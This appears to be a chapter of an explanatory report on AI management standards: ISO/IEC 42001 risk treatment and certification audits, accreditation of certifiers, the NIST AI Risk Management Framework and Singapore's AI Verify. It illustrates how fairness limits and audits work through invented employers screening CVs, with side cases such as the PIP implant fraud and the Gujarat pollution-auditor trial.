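Descriptions of the standard usually count nine control objectives, one for each area, although the life-cycle area has two. Annex A begins by stating that organisations don't have to use all of its controls and can design their own, so a control binds Alder only once Alder has determined that the control is necessary. This can mislead an outsider, because nearly all the controls use "shall".

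The organisation records these decisions in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has found necessary and its reasons for including or excluding controls. Alder's statement includes the data-quality control because past recruiters may have undervalued Group B's experience. It excludes the control on suppliers because Alder built the tool itself and bought no data, models or other components. It also includes a control that isn't in Annex A, under which a second recruiter rereads a sample of rejected CVs each month. Without this check, Alder couldn't estimate the true positive rate of the tool in use.

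The statement must give a reason for every exclusion, and an auditor can trace that reason back to the risk assessment. However, the standard allows an organization to exclude a control because its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. If Alder had rated bias as a minor risk, it could have cited that rating to justify leaving out half the data controls. It would still have needed an impact assessment, because Clauses 6 and 8 require one whatever Alder decides about Annex A.

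Finally, Alder writes a treatment plan. It will retrain the tool on the new judgements, and it expects a gap of about three points to remain. Managers designated by the organisation must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. At Alder, the head of recruitment does this. The standard sets no limit on the risk she may accept, and she doesn't have to be independent of the team that wants to launch the tool.

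### Fairness, accountability and transparency in the text

Neither "fairness" nor "bias" appears in Clauses 4 to 10 or in any of the 38 controls. The introduction names fairness among the concerns that an organisation's processes should manage. Annex B, which offers guidance on carrying out the controls, includes fairness in a list of eight areas of impact to consider. It also states that "if an organization defines 'fairness' as one objective", the organisation should build it into the system's requirements, data, training and testing. Annex C lists fairness as one of eleven possible objectives.

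The guidance on data quality in Annex B comes closest to requiring a fair result. It recommends that organisations consider the effect of bias and adjust the model and data until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case", but doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. Clause 6 obliges an organisation to consider the guidance in Annex B, but not to follow it or explain why it hasn't. Methods for treating bias are in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 12791.

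Agarwal and Nene similarly find that the standard doesn't directly address fairness but gives organisations a framework for addressing it. They examine it alongside India's standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, which uses a questionnaire to assess the risk of bias and then sets out ways to test for it, including analysis of metrics and scenarios. India therefore has standards for both an organisation's management of AI and the fairness of the system.

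The requirements for accountability are much stronger. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities, every objective needs a responsible person, and designated managers must accept the residual risk. This matches the modest definition of accountability as a named person and a record, but the people at Alder are accountable to Alder itself. If Alder adopts it, one of the controls gives outsiders a way to report adverse impacts, and the guidance includes unfairness as an example. A rejected applicant could use it to complain, but the control doesn't require Alder to reply.

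The requirements and controls don't use the word "transparency" either, though several concern it. Clause 7 requires Alder to determine what it will communicate about its management system, when, how and to whom. An Annex A control covers information for the system's users, who here are most naturally the recruiters. The applicants better fit a separate term in the standard's list of roles, "AI subjects". Another control covers interested parties in general, but it requires Alder only to determine and document its obligations to give them information. Unless the law or Alder's own policy creates such an obligation, an applicant may never learn that software ranked her CV.

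The standard therefore contains no fairness threshold and doesn't require an organisation to choose a group measure. The guidance on monitoring gives the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate into one number, as an example of a numerical target, but it doesn't mention calculating the score for each group. An overall target can easily hide a difference between groups. In the original table, the CV-screening tool's F1 score is 0.84 for Group A, 0.76 for Group B and 0.81 for everyone together, so the tool would meet an employer's overall minimum of 0.80 even though its score for Group B is below that.

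### Operation, audit and corrective action

Clauses 7 to 10 cover carrying out the plan. Under Clause 7, Alder makes sure that the recruiters who judge the test CVs are competent and keeps evidence of their training. Under Clause 8, it carries out the treatment plan, checks whether the plan works, and repeats both assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes a significant change. It keeps the results each time. Clause 9 requires Alder to decide what to monitor, how and when, and it chooses the quarterly test of true positive rates.

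Suppose Alder starts recruiting in a new region in June. The mix of applicants changes, and the next quarterly test shows a gap of eight points. Alder's own rule forbids any release with a gap above five points, but the product owner releases an update anyway. In September, Alder's internal auditors check the release record and the test results against that rule. Internal audits have to cover the organisation's own requirements as well as those in the standard, so the auditors record the release as a nonconformity in their report.

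Clause 10 then requires Alder to correct the problem and deal with its consequences. Alder withdraws the update, and recruiters reread the CVs that the tool has rejected since June and invite the people it should have selected. Alder must also look for the cause. It finds that the release form doesn't ask for the latest test result, so nothing prompted the product owner to compare the gap with the limit before approving the update. It finds out whether other teams use the same form, changes the form, and checks three months later whether the change worked. Alder records the nonconformity, its actions and their results. Top management considers trends in such cases when it reviews the management system, and records what it decides to improve.

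A named person let a problem through, but a routine check found it, and some applicants got interviews they would otherwise have lost. The process worked well here because Alder had set a limit on the gap between groups. An employer that monitored only overall accuracy could have had the same eight-point gap without any nonconformity, and its auditors would have had no reason to reopen any applications. Clause 10 also requires continual improvement, but only of the management system, so an organisation can improve its forms, training and reviews every year without narrowing the gap between groups.

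### Two employers with different limits

Birch, a second invented employer, has the same tool and receives the same 400 applications as in the original table. Few people from Group B work at Birch, and it concludes in its impact assessment that a tool that keeps their numbers low would do serious harm. Its risk criterion therefore allows selection rates to differ by at most ten points. Alder worries more about qualified people the tool rejects, so its criterion concerns true positive rates.

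Based on the figures in the table, Alder can release the tool, but Birch can't because the groups' selection rates differ by 17.5 points. To meet its limit without interviewing fewer people from Group A, Birch has to select at least 70 people from Group B instead of 55. Only ten of the rejected applicants in Group B are qualified, so at least five of the extra fifteen will be unqualified. If a new version of the tool selects 70 people from Group B, including all ten, that group's true positive rate rises to 100% while Group A's stays at 80%. Birch can release this version, but Alder can't, because the 20-point gap in true positive rates is four times its limit.

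Each employer would have to block the version that the other releases. Yet both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001, with written criteria, complete assessments, a reasoned statement of applicability and a manager's signature. Both are careful and honest, but they disagree about which difference matters, and the standard allows each to act on its own view.

The standard would also leave room for a worse employer to set its limit at 30 points and have a manager accept the result. An auditor could question whether that employer had really considered its impact assessment, but couldn't point to a number in the standard that it had exceeded. The main outside limit is the law. Every AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so Alder and the worse employer would both have to take account of any law restricting differences in selection rates. Dhiman likewise says that the standard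 governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contracts or law to define unacceptable risk.

### The case for and against flexibility

The standard applies to organisations of any size and type, and an annex lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy as example sectors. No single fairness limit would make sense in all of them. A hospital might accept many false alarms from a screening tool to avoid missing a sick patient, while a bank harms an honest customer each time it wrongly flags one as a fraudster. Even within recruitment, Alder and Birch have defensible reasons for choosing different measures. A committee that picked one number would have to overrule some of the standard's users, and would probably choose one loose enough for everyone to meet.

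The standard still has an effect despite its flexibility. Before adopting it, Alder might never have decided how large a gap was too large. Now it has written down a limit, it tests the tool against that limit, and somebody has signed for the remaining risk. Those records will be useful if the case goes to court or a new manager wants to know why the tool works as it does. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for a stronger kind of certification, accepts that an organisation has done "significant governance work" if it satisfies ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST.

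It objects that none of these requires evidence that an AI system benefits the communities it serves, and it argues that those communities should help define what benefit means, through established processes. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 recommends engagement with interested parties as only one of several considerations for the development process, so Alder could complete the whole cycle without speaking to any rejected applicants.

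Other critics focus on the AI system itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a certificate as evidence that a process is documented and audited, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". It adds that a management system built to the standard covers much of the work needed to comply with the EU AI Act, but doesn't give a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that the Act attaches to certain European standards. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI that controls physical equipment, and proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system without changing the verdict on conformity. It applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

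That division of labour seems reasonable. A management-system standard can hardly replace a test of the product, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't presented as a substitute. A more damaging criticism is that outsiders can't easily see how an organisation has used its freedom. The organisation has to make its policy and the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". It can choose whether to share the impact assessment, and it doesn't have to publish its risk criteria. An applicant who learns that Alder and Birch both conform can't tell which of them, if either, limits differences in selection rates.

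The standard could fix this without choosing a threshold. It could require any organisation whose AI makes decisions about people to name a measure of group differences, set a limit, and publish both along with the latest result. Hospitals and banks could still choose different measures, and the employer with the 30-point limit would have to defend it in public.

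## Certification audits and what a certificate proves

A rejected applicant can't read Alder's risk criteria, but she may see on its website that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To get one, Alder hires an outside certification body to audit its management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), the rulebook for certification bodies, states that certification demonstrates that the management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. Because each organisation sets its own policy and objectives, Alder's certificate would rest partly on its limit for true positive rates, and Birch's on its limit for selection rates.

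### Who checks the certifier

A certification body can apply for accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent to certify. Most countries have one national accreditation body, whose assessors review the certifier's procedures and watch its auditors at work. In September 2025 the British accreditation body, UKAS, was observing ISO/IEC 42001 audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. Unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so anyone relying on a certificate should first look for the accreditation body's symbol.

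Two standards apply to accredited certifiers of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, lists the requirements of both standards together, clause by clause.

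Accreditation for this work is recent. UKAS reported in September 2025 that seven certifiers were close to finishing the process and that twelve more had applied. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first to receive UKAS accreditation and already had accreditation from the Dutch body RvA. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March 2026. These counts of certifiers are a poor guide to how many organisations hold a certificate, because a single certifier can have a handful of AI clients or hundreds.

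The chain's obvious weakness is that Alder chooses and pays its certifier. Accredia (2020), the Italian accreditation body, describes clients' fees as a potential threat to impartiality, and gives the example of a certifier with so few clients that it depends on keeping each of them. The rules don't remove this conflict of interest, but they restrict what else the certifier can sell. It can't advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Nobody who has advised Alder on its management system should join the audit for at least two years afterwards, and the person who decides whether to grant the certificate can't be one of the auditors.

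### Competence and audit time

An information security auditor may know little about machine learning, so ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications. According to NABCB's checklist, which reproduces them, each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI systems. Each also needs at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team together must know about impact assessment, data quality, bias and machine-learning methods, and must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

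These requirements are sensible but modest. An auditor may know what bias is without ever having measured it in a working system. The standard also has a transition rule that, for up to two years after the year of publication, lets a team leader count three audits of information-security management in place of three audits of AI management. Some rule of this kind was unavoidable, because a new standard has no experienced auditors, but it means that the first certificates depend heavily on people trained in a neighbouring field.

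Time limits what even a good auditor can find. ISO/IEC 42006 has an annex for calculating it, and Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from a firm that advises on certification, attributes these figures to the standard:

| People working with AI | Days for an AI producer | Days for a developer, provider or user | Days for an organisation with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
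| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for a product's whole life cycle, from design to deployment. Alder both built its tool and uses it, so if 30 of its people work with AI, the starting figure is 11.5 auditor days. Two auditors would finish in just under six working days, including writing the report.

The starting figure depends on how many people run the AI, not how many it affects. A 30-person company whose tool screens ten million applicants a year starts from the same line of the table as Alder. The certifier should then adjust the figure for complexity and risk, and the final draft of the standard from ISO (2025) has a section on the factors to use. But even with a few extra days, an auditor can't do much independent testing.

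### Two stages and a sample

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the design of the management system by reading its documents, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether Alder is ready for stage 2. If Alder had never written a statement of applicability, for example, the auditors would point this out, and the certifier could postpone stage 2 while Alder wrote one.

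Stage 2 tests whether Alder does what it promised in its documents. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. One of them might ask the product owner to explain how she approves a release, then ask for the files on several past releases and look for the true positive rates in each. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the auditors to determine whether the organisation has identified the controls it needs for its risks and has achieved its AI objectives. They therefore have to check the gap between groups at Alder, which aims to keep it within five points, and the time saved at the employer whose only objective is to save recruiters' time.

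Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether Alder intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't audit properly without it, the audit can't go ahead until Alder provides access. But the certifier may decide that the auditors don't need it, so a certificate doesn't prove that they saw the company's training data or model.

The auditors won't have seen every record. At the closing meeting, they must tell the client that their evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain, and their report must include a similar disclaimer. Suppose Alder has 40 release files and the auditors pick eight at random. If the fairness test is missing from ten of the 40, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of those ten. If it is missing from only two, the chance is about 36%. An audit is therefore likely to reveal a step that a company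 routinely skips, but it can easily miss one skipped only twice, even if one of those two releases did most of the harm.

### Major and minor nonconformities

When auditors report a nonconformity, they have to name the requirement and the evidence. They can't list it as an "opportunity for improvement", and they can't suggest a solution, because that would be consultancy. They grade it as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't.

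Suppose the auditors find two problems. One of the recruiters who judged the test CVs has no training record, which is minor. Alder has also started using a second tool, which scores video interviews, without carrying out an impact assessment. This is probably major, because the process that should catch harm to applicants didn't operate at all. The certifier can't grant the certificate until it has checked that Alder has corrected the major problem. If it can't verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For the minor problem, it only has to accept Alder's plan to correct it, so a newly certified organisation can still have known faults in its management system.

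The bad release that Alder's internal auditors caught might not count against Alder in a certification audit. A certification auditor would treat the way Alder withdrew the release and reopened the applications as evidence that the management system works. That is a fair conclusion about the organisation, but the correction would do little for an applicant who took another job before Alder called her back.

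### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision and another the following year. These audits always cover internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes and progress towards the organisation's objectives, but they needn't cover the whole management system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the length of a surveillance audit at a third of the initial audit's, which for Alder would be about four auditor days. Before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers the whole system again, along with its record over the three years.

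Auditors visit Alder once a year, which is a long gap for a company that develops AI. Alder must tell its certifier without delay about anything that could affect its ability to meet the standard, such as a change of ownership or major changes to its processes. Retraining the CV-screening tool doesn't obviously count, since a management system is supposed to cope with new models. Alder could therefore retrain the tool every month and, by the next audit, have screened applicants with eleven or twelve versions that no outsider had examined. Between audits, Alder relies on its own quarterly test to check the tool.

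Between scheduled audits, a certifier may investigate a complaint with a short-notice or unannounced audit, and it must suspend the certificate if the management system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements. But someone has to complain to the certifier first, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know the certifier exists.

### Reading the scope of a certificate

A certificate names the organisation, its location, the standard, the certifier and the dates between which it is valid. The most informative part is the scope. Alder's might read:

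> Development and use of AI systems for recruitment at Alder's head office, in accordance with version 3 of the statement of applicability.

The words "for recruitment" exclude Alder's warehouse software, but Alder can't exclude part of the CV-screening tool. The certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If an outside company hosts the tool, Alder's risk assessment must cover that arrangement too. The version number, which ISO/IEC 42006 requires, identifies which selection of controls the auditors used. To learn what those controls are, a reader would have to ask Alder for the statement itself.

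A certificate's scope matters just as much at large AI companies. When Amazon Web Services announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, it listed four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The list did not include Rekognition, an AWS image-analysis service that can compare faces. A customer who read only the headline could easily have assumed that the certificate covered all of the company's AI.

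The certificate must also carry a notice that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Anthropic, for example, which announced its certification in January 2025, can advertise a certified management system, but it can't use the certificate to call its model Claude a certified product. A product mark requires a separate certification scheme with its own requirements. ISO/IEC 42006 allows such a scheme to reuse the results of a management-system audit, so companies don't pay for the same checks twice.

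On request, the certifier must confirm whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, except in special cases such as a security risk. Nearly everything else it learns about the client is confidential, including the audit report and its list of nonconformities. Applicants, customers and journalists therefore can't tell from a certificate whether a company passed easily or had to correct a dozen major faults. Confidentiality serves a purpose, because companies would show auditors less if they expected the details to become public.

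### The PIP breast implants

All of this assumes the organisation is honest with its auditors. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certified quality system for more than a decade. European law required manufacturers of such implants to have an independent body approve their quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The documents PIP showed the auditors specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it made itself.

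TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. Employees later described hiding the industrial materials before the auditors arrived. During those years the certifier did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French criminal court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013, and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of the victims of the fraud.

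Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. Her lawyers argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had compared PIP's delivery notes and invoices with PIP's output. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical-devices directive required of a certifier. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, in February 2017, the EU court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that national law determined whether they could claim damages.

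The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2018, however, France's highest civil court overturned a judgment in the certifier's favour and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Although the fraud was large and there was an agreed definition of the right silicone, it took more than ten years of litigation to establish what the certifier should have checked.

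An AI company could deceive its auditors more easily than PIP did. PIP had to hide drums of silicone, whereas Alder's product owner would only have to change a few figures in a spreadsheet of true positive rates. The auditors could catch her in the way Schmitt's lawyers proposed, by comparing records that different people keep for different purposes. If the spreadsheet shows that recruiters judged 400 test CVs in March, the recruiters' diaries should show when they did it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to verify information before they treat it as evidence, which allows this check but doesn't specify it.

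EU lawmakers responded to the scandal with a stricter regulation on medical devices, adopted in 2017. It requires certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples of the devices. Certifiers of AI management systems may make unannounced visits but are not required to do so regularly, and they are not required to test a model at all. ISO/IEC 42006 does require them to have insurance or equivalent cover for injury and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' revenue. A note limits this to damage that results from an organisation's failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and excludes product liability.

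### Changing who pays the auditor

PIP deceived its certifier, but a more common worry is that auditors notice a problem and leave it out of their reports because the client might hire someone else. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private auditor, whom each plant chose and paid.

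The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 in the ordinary system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a reformed one with several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

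In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

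This is much better evidence than the studies of process maturity, because the plants that got the reform were chosen at random. But all the changes were introduced together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the repeat measurements.

The incentive is the same in AI certification, where the client also picks the auditor and pays the fee. It very likely has some effect, but the size of the effect probably differs from that in Gujarat. Accredited certifiers face more supervision than the Gujarat auditors did, and a large one such as BSI would risk its business in many other standards if it were caught issuing false certificates. But a Gujarat auditor's lie was easier to expose, because anyone with the right instrument could measure the same chimney again. An AI management auditor who too readily accepts that Alder has "considered" its impact assessment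 is being lenient, but it would be hard to prove the judgement false.

The repeat measurements are therefore the most interesting part of the reform for AI, and the hardest to copy. When UKAS observes an audit, the auditors know they are being watched. A closer equivalent would be for a second team to re-audit a random sample of certified companies without seeing the first team's findings, and for the accreditation body to compare the two reports. If the teams often disagreed about which nonconformities were major, that would be worth knowing even if nobody had been dishonest. An accreditation body could organise this and fund it through a levy on certificates, without changing ISO/IEC 42001.

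### Getting more out of the same audit

Even a thorough and honest audit ends in a verdict on whether requirements are met, which leaves out much of what the auditors learned. *CEDAR-42001* proposes a method meant to preserve some of that information. The method divides Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. In the first stage, an assessor records the evidence on each question, and 26 fixed rules convert it into a finding, such as conformity or a minor nonconformity.

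In the second stage, the diagnosis, the assessor scores each practice from 0 to 4 on five criteria: whether it is documented, whether staff carry it out consistently, whether anyone monitors it, whether it improves, and whether it connects with related parts of the system. The assessor also records whether the practice belongs to the organisation's governance or to one of seven layers of the machine, such as sensing or decision-making. Software then compares the practice's maturity with a target that rises with the danger involved, and recommends an action.

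Surve, Shabtai and Elovici first applied their method to Meridian, a fictional operator of mobile robots for which they wrote a full set of documents. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (90%), but only 49 of those 143 practices (34%) reached the method's "high assurance" category, which depends on the scores for monitoring, improvement and connection. With other reasonable cut-offs, between 22% and 46% of the conforming practices reached that category.

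Meridian is a fictional company, so the percentages can't show how large the difference is at real ones, but the details are more useful. Meridian had good emergency stops and tested its stopping distances, but nobody monitored how well its AI models performed in service. It had also left the fleet's communication network, which carried the stop command, out of the scope of its management system. Because it had seven major nonconformities, a certifier would have had to refuse a certificate until Meridian corrected them. After that, it could have been certified even though it hardly monitored many of the practices it followed and documented.

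The second application concerns an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her along the road. Investigators also criticised how Cruise reported the accident to the authorities.

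The researchers could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from public documents. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities, as expected from documents that investigate a failure. Two nonconformities would have the same grade, major, in a simple list, but the diagnosis shows that they need different remedies. The one about the company's communication belonged to governance and requires better rules on disclosure. The one about the decision to move after a collision belonged to the layer that controls the vehicle, so engineers need to change and test the control software.

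None of this shows that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have prevented the accident. The standard came out two months after it, and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they coded the evidence. They say the method has no demonstrated predictive value, and nobody has yet checked whether two assessors would give the same practice the same scores. The method also doesn't test the machine itself. For Cruise, it could have flagged the control software for closer examination, but an engineer would still have had to put an obstacle under a car and see whether the car moved.

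## The NIST framework and Singapore's AI Verify: from voluntary guidance to a checklist

The best-known American document on managing AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US standards institute, released in January 2023 for voluntary use. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it contains no requirements against which auditors could report a nonconformity, and Dhiman notes that no certification exists for it. NIST is now revising this first version, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

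### Govern, map, measure and manage

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Alder, the invented employer with the CV-screening tool, might carry them out like this:

- **Govern:** Alder writes its AI policies, trains its staff and decides who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** It describes the tool's purpose, the people it could affect and the amount of risk Alder will tolerate. It should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the tool at all.
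- **Measure:** It chooses metrics and tests the tool, both before release and while recruiters are using it.
- **Manage:** It decides which risks to deal with first, treats them, and plans how to respond if something goes wrong.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* applies its govern function to the whole organisation, whereas the other functions can apply to a particular system. NIST expects most users to start with governing and then move to mapping, but they can use the functions in any order.

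NIST divides the functions into 19 categories, and the categories into subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) words the subcategories as outcomes, which describe how things should be once the work is done. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks". Under Measure 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented".

Measure 2.11 gives an auditor an action and a record to check, but no named actor or criterion. It doesn't specify who evaluates fairness, which groups they compare or how large a difference is acceptable. Alder could test the tool's true positive rates on 400 applications, or a manager could skim fifty CVs and write a page of impressions. Both would be evaluations with documented results, so an auditor couldn't use the text to reject the second.

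A few subcategories come closer to a criterion. Measure 2.6 includes demonstrating that a system's remaining safety risk doesn't exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. Users may also select only some subcategories, so a missing one isn't necessarily a failure. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

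The wording is loose because the framework is outcome-based, which Dhiman says keeps it applicable as the technology changes. The framework can also prompt useful admissions. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, so Alder would have to record that it doesn't know how many of the people it rejected were qualified.

### A fairness check in AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took a more concrete approach with AI Verify, a testing framework it launched with the country's data protection commission in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the companies consulted. In May 2025, the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, released an edition that covers generative AI as well as "traditional" AI, such as models that classify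 or predict.

AI Verify has eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. It lists several outcomes for each principle, one or more processes for each outcome, and the evidence that would show a company had carried out each process. The company then ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and adds an explanation if necessary.

One fairness outcome is a quantitative comparison of a traditional model's predictions with the truth. In the matching process, 7.1.1, the system's owner chooses a fairness metric for a sensitive feature, such as gender, and measures how far error rates differ between groups. The evidence is the documented test results. Alder would choose the true positive rate, file a printout that shows 80% for both groups, and tick "yes".

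This is more specific than NIST's Measure 2.11, because it specifies that the owner chooses and it requires numbers. But it sets no limit, so Alder could tick the same box even if the printout showed an eight-point gap. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that AI Verify doesn't define ethical standards and that nobody passes or fails.

The owner's choice of metric can therefore settle how the result looks. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists eight fairness metrics for the accompanying software. They form four mirror-image pairs, since a true positive rate of 80% is the same fact as a false negative rate of 20%. Applied to the original CV-screening figures, one metric from each pair gives these results:

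| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Precision | 89% | 73% | 16 |
| Share of rejected applicants who are unqualified | 82% | 93% | 11 |

Alder can honestly report no gap by choosing either of the top two rows. In the bottom row, Group A appears to be treated worse, because 18% of its rejected applicants were qualified, compared with 7% in Group B. The list doesn't include selection rates, which matter most to Birch, the other invented employer. Birch would have to calculate those separately and still report an error rate to complete process 7.1.1.

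Other fairness items make the choice less arbitrary. Under process 7.5.1, the owner documents how it selected its metrics, and the framework suggests a decision tree to help. Process 7.9.1 covers monitoring for "threshold violations" after release, which assumes the owner has set a threshold. Under process 7.7.1, the owner consults affected communities about the correct definition of fairness and keeps evidence that it did so. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, although AI Verify limits the consultation to cases "where feasible".

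### An accountability check

AI Verify Foundation describes accountability as clear internal governance for the proper oversight of AI. One of the outcomes is that everyone's roles and responsibilities are clear. Under process 9.5.2, a company that uses AI across several departments sets up a governance committee with people from data science, technology, risk and product teams. The expected evidence is documentation that the committee exists and that its membership is "sufficiently representative". The framework suggests including legal staff and people with a background in ethics or psychology.

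Alder could file the committee's terms of reference and membership list. An outsider could use these to check that nobody from the legal department is a member, but not whether the committee has ever met or stopped a release. Minutes of a meeting where members discussed the eight-point gap would be much better evidence, but the item doesn't mention minutes.

The process also lets companies that find a cross-department committee impractical give the job to their existing risk or compliance staff. However, it lists evidence only for a committee, so a small company that takes the alternative has to work out for itself what to file.

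### Which models the software can test

AI Verify's technical tests cover only three of the eleven principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. The software runs "black-box" tests, which give the model data and analyse its outputs without examining its internal workings. To test an image model's robustness, for example, the software blurs the pictures and compares the model's accuracy before and after.

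The toolkit works with tabular and image models, but its listed fairness methods are for tabular data. According to AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs*, uploaded models must either sort cases into two classes or predict a number, and developers must have trained them with one of several common software libraries. The foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* shows a typical case, a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

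Whether Alder can use the toolkit depends on how its CV-screening tool works. If the tool converts each CV into a table row, with columns for qualifications and years of experience, the fairness tests should apply. If a large language model reads the whole CV, Alder needs Project Moonshot, the foundation's separate toolkit for applications built on such models. Moonshot runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and supports red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* page, Moonshot now works with a starter kit for testing the safety of these applications.

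Methods for testing generative AI are less settled. In April, Enterprise Singapore announced in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that Singapore had proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming such systems. The foundation has also begun accrediting companies that test AI, but accreditation alone won't make their methods the same.

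### What a crosswalk can establish

A company that works in both countries won't want to do the same work twice. A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one framework with items in another, and NIST has published two that cover AI Verify, one in 2023 and one in 2025. After the first, IMDA announced that the frameworks "are aligned". Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. NIST is more cautious, warning on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that including a crosswalk there doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

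That caution applies to the 2023 crosswalk, which is very broad. NIST (2023) matched a category about having a culture that considers and communicates AI risk with all nine of AI Verify's fairness outcomes at the time. But a company can choose a fairness metric without changing its culture. NIST also matched six categories partly with "organisational considerations" that Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* described as still in development.

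The second crosswalk is more precise. It covers NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024, a companion document that identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST (2025) paired individual actions with individual AI Verify processes. Comparing the wording of three pairs on fairness, with the NIST text as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2* and myctrl.tools' *MS-2.11-004*, shows how much a pairing can hide:

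| NIST action | AI Verify process | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct fairness assessments to measure systemic bias | Run benchmarks and red-teaming for possible harms, including toxic output | A chatbot can be polite to everyone and still give one group worse advice |
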